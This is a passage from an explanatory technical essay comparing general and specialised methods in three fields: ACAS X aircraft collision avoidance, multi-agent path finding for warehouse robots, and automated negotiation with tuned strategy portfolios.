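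Without an advisory, the equipped aircraft stays at its level with probability 0.8 and drifts up or down one level with probability 0.1 each. With an advisory to climb or descend, it moves one level with probability 0.8 and stays where it is with probability 0.2, because the pilot is sometimes slow. The other aircraft flies level.

If the aircraft are at the same level one step before they pass, silence has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 100 = 80 and an advisory has an expected penalty of 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 40, so the advisory is better. If they are one level apart, silence has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is less than the 20 for any advisory, so silence is better.

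One step earlier, with the aircraft at the same level, silence leaves them at the same level with probability 0.8 and leads to a one-level gap with probability 0.2, so its expected cost is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34. An advisory has an expected cost of 20 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 36. Repeating this calculation for the other gaps gives the whole table.

| Gap between the aircraft | Two steps before passing | One step before passing |
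|---|---|---|
| Same level | Stay silent (34) | Climb or descend (40) |
| One level | Stay silent (12) | Stay silent (10) |
| Two levels | Stay silent (1) | Stay silent (0) |

Waiting is best at first, even though the aircraft are on a collision course, because they may drift apart and there is still time for an advisory. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the real ACAS X table may also delay its advisory until it is clearer which one will end up higher. This surprised many people who had worked for years on TCAS, which has no such delay.

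However, the best action depends on the costs assigned to each outcome. Waiting gives an 18% chance of a collision and an immediate advisory gives 12%. If a collision costs 1,000 instead of 100, waiting has an expected cost of 180 and an immediate advisory has an expected cost of 80, so the immediate advisory becomes the better choice. Whoever sets the costs decides how much risk is acceptable in exchange for fewer interruptions.

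### Simulated comparisons with TCAS

In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS. The article puts the reduction in collision risk at 47% in one sentence and 54% in another. It measures this risk by the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, a reduction of about 46%. The 54% appears to be the share of TCAS's risk that remained with ACAS X.

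Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson tested a later version in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (2013). They generated millions of encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. They ran TCAS and ACAS X on the same flight paths, with the same models of sensor noise and pilot response. The risk ratio was 3.60% with TCAS and 1.48% with ACAS X, a reduction of 59%.

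To measure alerts, the researchers replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. ACAS X issued 59% fewer alerts than TCAS according to the paper's abstract and summary table, or 50% fewer according to its main text. It also issued 28% fewer instructions to climb or descend, which are more disruptive. Much of the improvement came from encounters in which aircraft were legally separated by 500 feet. When two level aircraft approached head-on with that separation, TCAS always issued an alert and ACAS X never did.

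The alert figures probably overstate ACAS X's advantage. The recordings came from encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, so they could not show cases where only ACAS X would have done so. The developers also used the recordings to tune ACAS X, so these were not held-out scenarios. Later FAA studies, as summarised by the NTSB, found that the airliner version improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65% compared with TCAS. The safety advantage was much smaller than in 2013, but the studies used different sets of encounters, so the change may come from the tests as well as from the system.

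ACAS X needed human judgement to achieve these results. Holland and colleagues went through nine versions in fifteen months. The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team increased the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which amounts to a hand-written rule against reversing twice. They also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one, because early versions issued climb and descend advisories too often.

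Experts were therefore still correcting bad behaviour case by case, as they had with TCAS, but they now adjusted costs and let the computer work out the consequences. This was faster. Nine revisions took fifteen months, while TCAS 7.1 took nearly six years, although that included validation of the finished product.

### Where specialisation returned

Approaches to closely spaced parallel runways caused the most problems for the single general table. In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS in these encounters, an increase of 38%. Aircraft landing side by side are close together but in little danger unless someone makes a mistake. The developers had not included such approaches in their model, so the table computed from it could not account for this.

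The solution was a separate table for the procedure. The pilot selects the aircraft on the neighbouring runway, and ACAS X applies the special table to that aircraft and the general table to all other traffic. In effect, this is a portfolio of two methods, and the pilot chooses where each applies. The pilot knows which runway each aircraft is meant to use, and the sensors cannot detect this.

Different kinds of aircraft also needed their own versions. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), a presentation for the FAA, lists separate ones for large drones, small drones and helicopters, besides the one for airliners.

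| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Replaces TCAS on airliners |
| ACAS Xo | Handles special procedures, such as parallel approaches |
| ACAS Xu | Protects large drones |
| ACAS sXu | Protects small drones |
| ACAS Xr | Protects helicopters |

One reason is that TCAS works only on aircraft that can meet performance criteria such as a climb rate of 2,500 feet per minute, as FlightGlobal reports, and many small aircraft cannot. Another is that a drone may have to avoid aircraft without transponders, which it needs radar or cameras to detect. Light aircraft also could not send coordination messages over the data link that airliners use, so Kochenderfer and colleagues expected the version for light aircraft to need another mechanism.

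For the airliner version, the developers replaced the logic that chooses an advisory but kept TCAS's hand-designed protocol for coordination between aircraft. Aircraft with the new system will fly alongside aircraft that use TCAS for many years, and a better protocol would have been of little use if half the aircraft did not follow it.

All the versions use the same method, so engineers can build a new one by changing the model and the penalties instead of writing new rules. Each version still needs its own tuning, testing and approval, which take far longer than the ten-minute calculation. Developers completed the performance standards for the airliner version in 2018, but the NTSB reported that those for helicopters were still in draft in early 2026. Unmanned Airspace reported that a draft European standard covering helicopters was open for comments until 4 May 2026.

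### Checking a table of numbers

The 2010 report proposed computed logic but acknowledged that engineers may be unable to understand such logic by reading it. An engineer can read a TCAS rule and judge whether it makes sense, but can't do the same with a table of millions of numbers. The report concluded that people in aviation safety would need to test the table in simulations and flights and also gain confidence in the methods that produced it.

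The contrast is weaker than it appears, because engineers could read every rule in TCAS and still fail to predict what a change would do. A computed table can also be inspected in other ways. Holland and colleagues charted the advisory at each altitude and time, which showed at a glance that ACAS X gave no advisory at 500 feet, and they examined hundreds of encounters individually. But charts and simulations cover only the cases someone has drawn or generated, so they could miss a dangerous entry in the table.

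Formal verification can cover those gaps by proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement in every case allowed by stated assumptions. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) applied it to ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They identified the positions and speeds from which an aircraft following a given advisory would be certain to avoid a near mid-air collision, and checked the proof with theorem-proving software. They then compared these safe regions with the advice from a development version of ACAS X and found cases in which the advice was unsafe by their theorem.

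A method that minimises average cost can be expected to produce such unsafe cases. In the toy encounter, the computer chose the action with the higher chance of a collision because the cost assigned to the advisory was too high. Average results from simulations can hide a decision like this, but a proof can expose it so that engineers can change the costs or the model. The unsafe cases are therefore a good reason to verify computed tables, but not to return to hand-written rules, which can also contain unsafe cases.

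Proofs guarantee safety only if aircraft move as the proofs assume, and at Überlingen one crew did the opposite of what TCAS advised. The transition probabilities in ACAS X allow for a range of pilot responses but do not guarantee a safe outcome for each, so engineers need evidence from both proofs and probabilistic models.

### Slow adoption

Regulators have accepted ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, but airlines have been slow to adopt it. According to Maggard, nobody had applied for certification under the FAA's standard for it by September 2023. European law still required TCAS version 7.1, and the NTSB says Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment they could not certify for Europe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) removed that obstacle by allowing large aeroplanes to carry either TCAS 7.1 or ACAS Xa. It does not allow the other versions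 of ACAS X as alternatives. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, describes ACAS Xa as the only version shown to be equivalent to TCAS 7.1 in European airspace.

In February 2026, the NTSB reported that no ACAS Xa systems were in operation. The International Federation of Airworthiness says that ACAS Xa is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft, but the NTSB's account is more specific and explains what held deployment back. The FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in March 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing designs, and no rule requires airlines to switch. The NTSB has recommended such a rule for both new and existing aircraft. The House Armed Services Committee's bill, the *ALERT Act* (2026), drafted in February, would instead set up a committee to develop recommendations for selected aircraft.

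The NTSB made its recommendations after an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet's TCAS issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory, because the jet was below the 900-foot cutoff.

*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) presents simulations of how newer equipment might have performed. ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier, but it has the same cutoff as TCAS. In the simulations, fitting the helicopter with a development version of ACAS Xr reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 50%, and lowering ACAS Xa's cutoff to 300 feet reduced it by more than 90%.

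## Robots sharing a floor: why no path-finding algorithm wins everywhere

Unlike a collision-avoidance computer, warehouse software can prevent most conflicts by planning the robots' routes before they move. Computer scientists call the task of routing every robot to its goal without collisions *multi-agent path finding*. The same problem comes up at airports, where vehicles tow aircraft, and in video games, where hundreds of characters cross the same map.

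The robots usually have one owner, so only their plans conflict, not their interests. Even so, none of the dozens of path-finding algorithms researchers have written is best on every map. Researchers have responded by building portfolios of algorithms with a selector that chooses among them, and more recently by training a single planner on many kinds of map.

### The problem and its costs

The standard version divides the floor into cells and time into steps. At each step, a robot waits or moves to a neighbouring cell. Two robots collide if they are in the same cell at the same step or if they swap cells.

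*Where Paths Collide* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual measures of how long a plan takes. *Makespan* is the time at which the last robot arrives. *Flowtime*, also called the sum of costs, is the total of the arrival times. The two measures can favour different plans. If two robots each arrive after 5 steps, the makespan is 5 and the flowtime is 10. If one arrives after 2 steps and the other after 7, the flowtime falls to 9 but the makespan rises to 7.

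Algorithms can find some set of collision-free routes fairly quickly, but finding the set with the lowest makespan or flowtime is *NP-hard*, or at least as hard as a large class of problems that no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. The difficulty comes from the number of ways to combine the robots' moves. A robot on a grid has up to five options at each step, so 20 robots have up to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, joint moves per step.

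The standard version also ignores the robots' shapes, and because every move takes exactly one step, it doesn't allow diagonal shortcuts. Combrink, Roselli and Fabian (2026), in *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding*, compared the standard version's best plans with those of a richer model that includes shapes, continuous time and diagonal moves. The richer model improved flowtime by an average of at least 5% on narrow maps and 17% on open ones. Most researchers still use the standard version, for which algorithms can find optimal plans for a hundred or more robots and good plans for thousands.

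### Conflict-based search

*Conflict-based search*, one of the most influential optimal algorithms, starts by ignoring collisions and then repairs them one at a time. In this example, two robots share a grid with columns A to D and rows 1 to 4. Robot 1 has to go from A2 to D3, and robot 2 from B1 to C4. These starts and goals come from *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* (Li, Harabor and colleagues, 2021).

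1. Plan each route alone. Robot 1 takes A2–B2–C2–D2–D3 and robot 2 takes B1–B2–B3–B4–C4. Each needs four steps, so the flowtime is 8.
2. Find the first collision. Both robots are in B2 at step 1.
3. Branch into two cases. Case X forbids robot 1 from being in B2 at step 1, and case Y forbids robot 2 from being there.
4. Replan the restricted robot. In case X, robot 1 takes A2–A3–B3–C3–D3, which still needs only four steps but runs into robot 2 in B3 at step 2. In case Y, robot 2 takes B1–C1–C2–C3–C4 and runs into robot 1 in C2 at step 2.
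5. Repeat from step 2 with whichever case has the lowest flowtime, and stop when that case has no collisions.

Suppose the algorithm continues with case X and also forbids robot 1 from being in B3 at step 2. No four-step route is left, so robot 1 waits one step in A2 and then follows its original route. This avoids robot 2 and gives a flowtime of 9. The algorithm cannot stop yet, because other cases still have a flowtime of 8 and one of them might be free of collisions. It must branch five times in all before every remaining case has a flowtime of 9.

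The plan it then returns is always optimal. Any collision-free plan keeps at least one of the two robots out of the disputed cell at that moment, so branching never loses a solution. Each case also has the lowest flowtime its restrictions allow, so the cases that branch from it cannot have a lower one.

In this example, the two robots' shortest routes cross in a block of four cells, and every pair of four-step routes collides somewhere in it, so one robot has to wait. Most of the work goes into ruling out plans that could never succeed. Li and colleagues showed that the number of cases grows exponentially with the size of the block, so even two robots on a large open floor can exhaust the time limit.

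They wrote a special rule for this pattern. In the example, the rule splits the search into two cases, one that bars robot 1 from C2 at step 2 and C3 at step 3, and one that bars robot 2 from B3 at step 2 and C3 at step 3. Either restriction forces that robot to wait, so the algorithm branches once instead of five times. They added rules for two other patterns: robots that meet head-on in a narrow corridor, and a robot that has stopped at its goal in another's way. Together the rules cut the number of cases the algorithm examined by a factor of up to about 10,000, and the final plan was still optimal.

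A more general technique, *mutex propagation*, can detect many such patterns automatically. Li and colleagues' hand-written rules substantially outperformed it, partly because they took less computing time and also covered crossings where a robot had an equally short route around. The specialised rules made a general method faster without reducing the range of maps it could solve.

### Planning in order of priority

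*Prioritised planning* gives up the guarantee of an optimal plan in exchange for speed. It puts the robots in order and gives the first one its shortest route. Each later robot gets the shortest route that avoids the robots already planned, and the planner never revisits a route. On the grid above, robot 1 keeps its four-step route and robot 2 waits one step. This plan takes two route searches and has a flowtime of 9, which conflict-based search needed five branchings to reach.

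Planning routes for one robot at a time fails on some maps. Suppose two robots stand next to each other at the closed end of a corridor that opens into a wide area at the other end, and they have to exchange places. *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) gives an example of this kind. Both robots need to drive out, pass each other and return. But whichever robot plans first takes its one-step route and stays at its goal, which leaves the other with no way through. Conflict-based search can solve this because it doesn't require the same robot to give way every time.

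The order in which robots plan sometimes determines whether they can find a solution. Ma, Harabor and colleagues (2018), in *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, give the example of a corridor of five cells with a passing bay beside the middle one. Robot 1 has to travel from one end to the other, and robot 2 from the middle cell to the second. If robot 1 plans first, robot 2 waits in the bay until robot 1 has passed. If robot 2 plans first, it parks in the second cell and blocks robot 1. Designers have set the order at random or by distance to the goal, and some recent systems use a language model to decide which robot should yield.

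Ma and colleagues also proved that any priority order works if every robot can wait indefinitely at its start and at its goal without blocking the others, because each robot can then stay where it is until those ahead of it have finished. They developed an algorithm that changes the order when robots collide, and it planned paths for 600 robots in less than a minute on maps that meet this condition. A warehouse designer can therefore prevent the worst conflicts, before anyone chooses an algorithm, by leaving enough room around the parking places.

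### Choosing an algorithm for each problem

Since the best algorithm depends on the map and on where the robots are going, a selector might do better than any single algorithm. Sigurdson, Bulitko and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Algorithm Selection in Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, tested this on 20 maps from the video game *Baldur's Gate II*, with between 564 and about 51,600 open cells. Each problem had 300 characters and a limit of 30 seconds. The portfolio contained three fast algorithms without guarantees:

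- WHCA\* has characters reserve cells for the next few steps in a shared table and plan around each other's reservations.
- FAR turns most rows and columns into one-way lanes and makes characters wait when the way ahead is blocked.
- BMAA\* has each character plan a short distance ahead and treat the others as moving obstacles.

The researchers measured the percentage of characters that reached their goals. They used seven patterns of starts and goals, four of which appear below.

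| Pattern | BMAA\* | FAR | WHCA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts and goals | 79.4 | 75.3 | 68.9 |
| Everyone crosses from one side to the other | 69.4 | 83.7 | 56.4 |
| Two groups swap sides | 64.4 | 48.5 | 34.5 |
| Everyone moves from one crowded spot to another | 33.8 | 37.8 | 36.7 |
| All seven patterns | 65.7 | 66.1 | 54.6 |

FAR and BMAA\* are almost equal overall, but FAR is 14 points ahead when all agents cross in the same direction and 16 points behind when two groups swap sides.

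The selector was a standard image-recognition network that received a picture of each problem, with starts in green and goals in red. It raised the completion rate from 66.1% with FAR alone to 76.6%. A perfect selector would have reached 80.8%, so the network achieved about 70% of the possible gain. However, the researchers split the problems at random into training and test sets, so the test problems came from maps that were also in the training set.

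WHCA\* had the lowest completion rate overall and did not lead on any of the seven patterns, but it was the best choice for about 35% of the test problems. When several algorithms brought every character to its goal, the researchers preferred the one with the shortest total distance, which was often WHCA\*. An algorithm with a low completion rate can therefore still be worth including in a portfolio.

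Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *No Panacea in Planning*, found smaller gains with a more varied portfolio. It had five algorithms, including conflict-based search and prioritised planning, and they ran all five on the field's standard set of maps to produce about 90,000 problems. They scored each algorithm on a weighted sum of running time and plan cost, and judged selectors by the *gap*:

gap = (selector's average score − perfect selector's score) / (best single algorithm's score − perfect selector's score).

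The gap is 0 for a perfect selector and 1 for always using the best single algorithm. The 2019 selector's completion rate gives a gap of about 0.29 by the same formula. Chen and colleagues' best selectors had gaps between 0.71 and 0.87, depending on the weight given to plan cost. Several others had a gap of 1 because they learned to choose the same algorithm every time. The two studies used different algorithms and measures, so the gaps are only roughly comparable.

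The same experiments show why accuracy is a poor way to judge a selector. One network chose the best algorithm for 81% of problems but had a gap of 19, far worse than using no selector. Its gap was so large because the score counted each run that failed to finish as five times the time limit. After the researchers retrained it to reduce the expected loss instead, its accuracy fell to 79% and its gap to 0.87. Designers who build portfolios of bargaining strategies for negotiating programs also have to consider how much each wrong choice would worsen the outcome.

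### What a selector needs to know

The 2019 pictures showed where the agents started and where the goals were, but not which goal belonged to which agent. If 300 agents each have a goal nearby, there is little conflict. If the same goals are reassigned so that every agent has to cross the map, there may be gridlock, but the picture is identical. *Empirical Hardness in Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Ren, Ewing and colleagues, 2025) identifies this missing information as a reason for the limited performance of early selectors. Later selectors add each agent's shortest path to the picture.

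Chen and colleagues gave their networks seven layers of input. Three showed the obstacles, starts and goals. Two showed how often robots would visit each cell if they took shortest paths and ignored each other, and the last two showed how often those paths, or slightly longer ones, would collide there. Conflict-based search starts from much the same information, so these layers give the selector a rough estimate of the conflicts to come.

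Maps of different sizes cause another problem, because image-recognition networks need inputs of a fixed size. Earlier researchers shrank or stretched the pictures. This is harmless for a photograph, but shrinking a map may blur away a gap one cell wide, which is a bottleneck because robots move one cell per step. The alternative is to surround a small map with obstacles until it is large enough. Chen and colleagues got the best results by padding the obstacle, start and goal layers this way and resizing most of the traffic layers, although the advantage was modest.

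Other selectors use hand-picked measures, such as the density of obstacles or the average distance to a goal. Ren and colleagues object that these don't capture the shape of the map, and two maps with the same number of obstacles can differ enormously in difficulty. *Betweenness centrality* does reflect shape. It is high for a cell that lies on many shortest paths. Such cells are often choke points, and maps that have them tend to be harder. But this finding assumes random starts and goals, which real warehouses don't have. The review concludes that no algorithm consistently beats the others and that researchers still understand little about why some problems are harder than others.

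### The no-free-lunch theorem

Roughly, the *no-free-lunch theorem* for search rules out a universally good algorithm, but only under a strong assumption.

Take a finite set of candidate solutions and a finite set of possible costs. A problem *f* assigns a cost to each candidate. An algorithm tests candidates one at a time, never repeats one, and learns nothing about *f* except the costs of those it has tested. Let *c*(*f*, *m*, *a*) be the score of algorithm *a* on problem *f* after *m* tests, by any measure that depends only on the costs found so far. Then, for any two algorithms *a* and *b*, any *m* and any score *k*,

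the number of problems *f* with *c*(*f*, *m*, *a*) = *k* equals the number of problems *f* with *c*(*f*, *m*, *b*) = *k*,

where *f* ranges over every possible assignment of costs to candidates. If all these problems are equally likely, every algorithm has the same average performance.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are two candidate plans, each either good or bad, and time to test only one. The four possible problems are good–good, good–bad, bad–good and bad–bad. Testing either plan finds a good one in two of the four. If good–bad never occurs in practice, testing the second plan succeeds in two of the remaining three problems, and testing the first in only one.

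Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that the no-free-lunch result holds for a smaller set of equally likely problems exactly when the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that if the set contains a problem, it also contains every problem made by shuffling the same costs among the candidates. Realistic sets rarely meet this condition. A limit on how sharply the cost can change between similar candidates is enough to break it. Path finding normally has such a limit, since moving one robot's route over by a cell seldom changes its length much, and shuffling the costs would produce problems that no floor plan could create. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) adds that weighting all problems equally puts nearly all the weight on ones that are close to random. Conflict-based search also reads the map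 and locates the collisions, which the algorithms covered by the theorem cannot do.

The theorem therefore neither rules out nor guarantees a general planner that works well on warehouses, mazes and offices. Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that weighting all problems equally is a mathematical tool and not a claim about the world, but that showing real problems are unequally likely does not by itself justify any particular algorithm. The algorithm has to suit the problems that actually occur. The same is true of selectors. Wolpert points out that, averaged over all possible problems, choosing the method with the worst past results does as well as choosing the one with the best. Experiments are needed to determine whether one general planner can match a set of specialists.

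### One learned planner or several specialists

Researchers can make this comparison with planners that learn from examples, because they can train the same kind of network on one type of map or on many. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) describes a system that learns which robots to give priority. The researchers trained it on one warehouse layout with 120 robots, and it remained useful without retraining on four rearranged versions of that warehouse. They left warehouses of other sizes to future work.

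Suzuki and Okumura (2026), in *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, compared specialists with a general planner. They made four copies of a small network that chooses a robot's next move from its surroundings, then trained each copy further on one type of map: mazes, warehouses, rooms or randomly scattered obstacles. A selector combined the four networks' outputs, with weights that could differ for each robot at each step. The general planner was a single larger network trained on all four types of map.

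The specialists did well on their own maps but not always on others. The warehouse network, for example, did worse than the original on mazes and random obstacles. Combining the specialists fixed this, and together they solved 91.6% of 2,800 test problems, some on layouts that none of the networks had trained on. The single network solved 94.9%. It was about 16% larger than the combination, but size probably doesn't explain the result, because the single network also solved more problems (87.3% to 83.4%) when both used an older design and were the same size. The selector contributed little, since giving all four specialists equal weight solved 90.3%.

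Training explains part of the difference. The single network had been trained by trial and error on all four types of map, while the selector had only been trained to imitate good plans. When Suzuki and Okumura trained the selector and specialists together, the two approaches performed equally well on the four familiar types, each with a success rate about 14 percentage points above that of the original small network. The single network still did better on one unfamiliar layout, a map of stripes, where it gained 33 points and the combination gained 24. On an unfamiliar sorting centre, neither improved noticeably.

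Wang and colleagues found that most tests of learned planners involved only 10 to 100 robots. Suzuki and Okumura tested theirs with up to 100,000 on a large map with random obstacles, and the single network brought 99.7% of them to their goals, slightly more than the combination did. It was also faster, because the combination has to run all four specialists for every robot at every step.

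## Automated negotiation: one strategy, tuned strategies and portfolios

Warehouse robots usually have one owner, whose planner can make one of them wait. Agents that work for different owners need a reason to give way, and they usually negotiate to find one. They exchange offers until both prefer an offer to no deal, or until time runs out.

Designers must choose a protocol for the negotiation and a strategy for each agent, and either can be general or specialised. There is more evidence about strategies, because researchers have entered them in an annual competition since 2010.

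### One protocol for each class of problem

In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein took a middle course between one protocol for all applications and a separate one for each. They sorted applications into formal classes, called domains, and worked out which protocols suit each class. The designer of a new application can then check which domain's definition it meets.

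In a *task-oriented domain*, agents have separate lists of tasks and cannot get in each other's way. Two postmen, for example, might swap letters to shorten their rounds. If they can't agree on a swap, each walks the same round he would if the other did not exist, so neither has to accept a deal that leaves him worse off than working alone.

A *state-oriented domain* is broader, because one agent's actions can have side effects on another. It consists of four things:

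- *S*, the set of all possible states of the world
- *A*, the list of agents
- *J*, the set of joint plans, each of which specifies what every agent does and in what order
- *c*, the cost of each agent's role in each joint plan

An agent's goal is a set of states, any of which satisfies the goal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of a couple with one car. On a weekday both want to drive to work, and whoever takes the car prevents the other from using it. At the weekend the husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, and his wife accidentally helps him when she takes the car out to drive to a baseball game.

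An encounter between two such agents may be cooperative, a compromise or a conflict. In a cooperative encounter, both agents can achieve their goals and each can do at least as well as it would alone. In a compromise, both can achieve their goals, but at least one would have done better alone. In a conflict, no state satisfies both agents' goals.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein give each goal a *worth* and value a deal by subtracting the effort the agent's role takes. Suppose getting to work is worth 60 minutes of effort to the husband, and his drive takes 20 minutes if he has the car to himself and 35 if he drops his wife off first. The shared trip then has a value of 60 − 35 = 25, and he can accept it. The more obvious measure, the effort a deal saves compared with acting alone, fails in a compromise like this one. It gives the shared trip a value of 20 − 35 = −15, so he should refuse it even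 if the alternative is an argument that makes both of them late.

Their Unified Negotiation Protocol works in all three kinds of encounter. Agents with compatible goals bargain over which joint plan to follow. Agents with incompatible goals can still cooperate up to a point. Suppose two robots want to build different towers on a spot where an old tower stands. They could clear the spot together and then toss a coin to decide which tower to build. Sometimes both agents prefer a partial deal like this even though a joint plan could achieve both goals, for instance because that plan takes nearly as much effort as the goals are worth.

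When agents place unlimited worth on their goals, every deal looks equally good to them, because unlimited worth minus any cost is still unlimited. Zlotkin and Rosenschein address this by having each agent count the cost of cleaning up after itself. They show that two such "tidy" agents can reach agreement in every state-oriented encounter where both goals can be achieved.

Private information makes such guarantees harder to get. Two cars at a junction can tell from their lanes where each wants to go, but not how much the other values getting through. If they have to declare this value before they negotiate, one may gain by lying. Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose a strict and a tolerant mechanism for this situation. The strict one is more stable, meaning that agents have less reason to depart from the recommended strategy, but the tolerant one is more efficient.

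They also left open how agents would find good deals, and expected that this might require domain-specific algorithms. As with the message protocol that Wagner and colleagues described, the rules are general, but someone still has to write the strategies.

### A competition for strategies

In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), all agents follow the same protocol and only their strategies differ. Researchers submit programs that negotiate on a shared software platform called GENIUS, which now contains more than 100 of them. In the usual two-agent contest, the agents take turns, and on each turn an agent can accept the last offer, make a counter-offer or walk away. They typically have 60 seconds to agree, and both get nothing if they miss the deadline.

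Most scenarios cover several issues. An agent's payoff from a deal is

*u* = Σ *wᵢ* · *sᵢ*(*vᵢ*),

where *vᵢ* is the option that the deal contains for issue *i*, *sᵢ* scores that option from 0 to 1, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. Suppose a buyer and a seller of office chairs have to settle the delivery date and the length of the warranty. The buyer wants early delivery (weight 0.8) and a long warranty (0.2). The seller wants late delivery (0.3) and a short warranty (0.7).

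| Deal | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Early delivery, long warranty | 1.0 | 0 |
| Early delivery, short warranty | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Late delivery, long warranty | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Late delivery, short warranty | 0 | 1.0 |

Early delivery with a short warranty gives both agents most of what they want. But each knows only its own weights and has to guess the other's from the offers it receives.

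Deciding when to concede is also difficult. An agent that holds out until the last second does very well against an opponent that gives in, but gets nothing against one that is equally stubborn. The best strategy therefore depends on the opponent as well as the scenario. In *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020) note that no single strategy is best in all settings, although researchers have kept designing fixed ones.

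### Tuning a strategy automatically

Renting and colleagues built an agent with 13 adjustable settings and had a computer choose their values. Three settings control its offers, four control when it accepts, and six control how it searches for suitable deals. To choose an offer, the agent scores possible deals by

*F*(*t*) × own payoff + (1 − *F*(*t*)) × how well the deal suits the opponent,

where *t* is the fraction of the time that has passed and *F*(*t*) = *δ*(1 − *t*^(1/*e*)). The setting *δ* is the weight the agent puts on its own payoff at the start, and *e* determines how quickly that weight falls. If *δ* is 1, the weight halfway to the deadline is 0.29 for *e* = 2, 0.5 for *e* = 1 and 0.999 for *e* = 0.1. An agent with a low *e* hardly concedes anything until just before the deadline.

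The training set had 20 opponents and 56 scenarios. Testing one combination of settings on all of it takes 1,120 one-minute negotiations, or more than 18 hours, so the researchers could not test many combinations in full. They used SMAC, a general tuning program that others had applied to solvers for logic and optimisation problems. It works as follows:

1. Try some combinations of settings in a few negotiations and record the payoffs.
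2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the payoff from the settings and from features of the opponent and scenario.
3. Test the most promising combinations against the best one so far, and drop those that do badly early on.
4. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

The tuned agent won a tournament against past competitors, in negotiations not used in training. Its average payoff was 5.1% higher than the next-best agent's. Without the tuned agent in the tournament, the winner's margin would have been only 0.012%.

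SMAC plays much the same role here as dynamic programming does in ACAS X. The method is general, and the facts about the application come from the training opponents and scenarios. However, SMAC produces one fixed strategy for all opponents and scenarios.

### From one strategy to a portfolio

In *Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining*, Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2022) used the same adjustable agent to produce several strategies and a selector. Earlier portfolios reused existing competition programs. Ilany and Gal chose among such programs based only on the scenario, not the opponent, and did not win the competition.

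The 2022 portfolio came from a program called HYDRA, which first tunes the agent for the best average payoff over all the training negotiations. It then tunes the agent again, scoring a candidate strategy in each negotiation by its own payoff or the existing portfolio's, whichever is higher. Suppose the portfolio gets 0.9 against one opponent and 0.4 against another. A candidate that gets 0.3 and 0.7 against them has an average payoff of only 0.5, but its score is the average of 0.9 and 0.7, which is 0.8. Strategies therefore score well if they do well where the portfolio is weak. Four rounds of tuning produced four strategies.

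All four strategies in the portfolio were variations on one tough bargaining style, and none was generous. Their values of *e* ranged from 0.002 to 0.062, so with a tenth of the time left, the weight on their own payoff had fallen by less than a fifth.

Another program, AutoFolio, built the selector by trying several classification methods. The selector uses features of the scenario, such as the number of issues and how unequal their weights are, and features of the opponent, such as how far it concedes and how long it takes to agree. The agent can learn about an opponent only by negotiating with it, so it uses its best all-round strategy for the first two encounters.

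The researchers used 36 past ANAC agents, 20 for training and 16 for testing. They kept 28 of their 84 negotiation problems for testing, counting each side of a scenario as a separate problem. One energy scenario was used for both training and testing, but the other test scenarios were new. In training, the selector did no better with four strategies than with three, so the final agent used three. Four did slightly better in testing (0.784 against 0.776). The agent won the tournament with an average payoff of 0.788, compared with 0.752 for the runner-up, MetaAgent. The paper reports a margin of 5.6%, but the two averages give 4.8%. The agent also did 6.2% better than its own best all-round strategy, which averaged 0.742 when used alone.

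That all-round strategy was comparable to the tuned agent from 2020, but its average was below MetaAgent's. Winning one tournament by 5.1% evidently did not guarantee winning another. One of the other strategies averaged 0.754 in the tests, although it had done worse in training. The portfolio's advantage over that strategy was only about 4.5%, but nobody could have known beforehand which strategy to choose.

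The selector was much better with familiar opponents than with new ones. It achieved about 90% of the improvement that a perfect selector would have made over the all-round strategy in the training negotiations, but in new negotiations it achieved about 40% in one test and 50% in the tournament. The selector's errors reduced performance more than the small size of the portfolio did. With perfect selection, the three strategies would have averaged 0.832, and adding the fourth would have raised that only to 0.840.

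The agent with the highest payoff was also not the best at resolving conflicts, as this selection from the results shows.

| Agent | Own payoff | Opponent's payoff | Sum | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio agent | 0.788 | 0.627 | 1.414 | 92.3% |
| MetaAgent | 0.752 | 0.634 | 1.386 | 89.4% |
| MadAgent | 0.669 | 0.536 | 1.204 | 76.8% |
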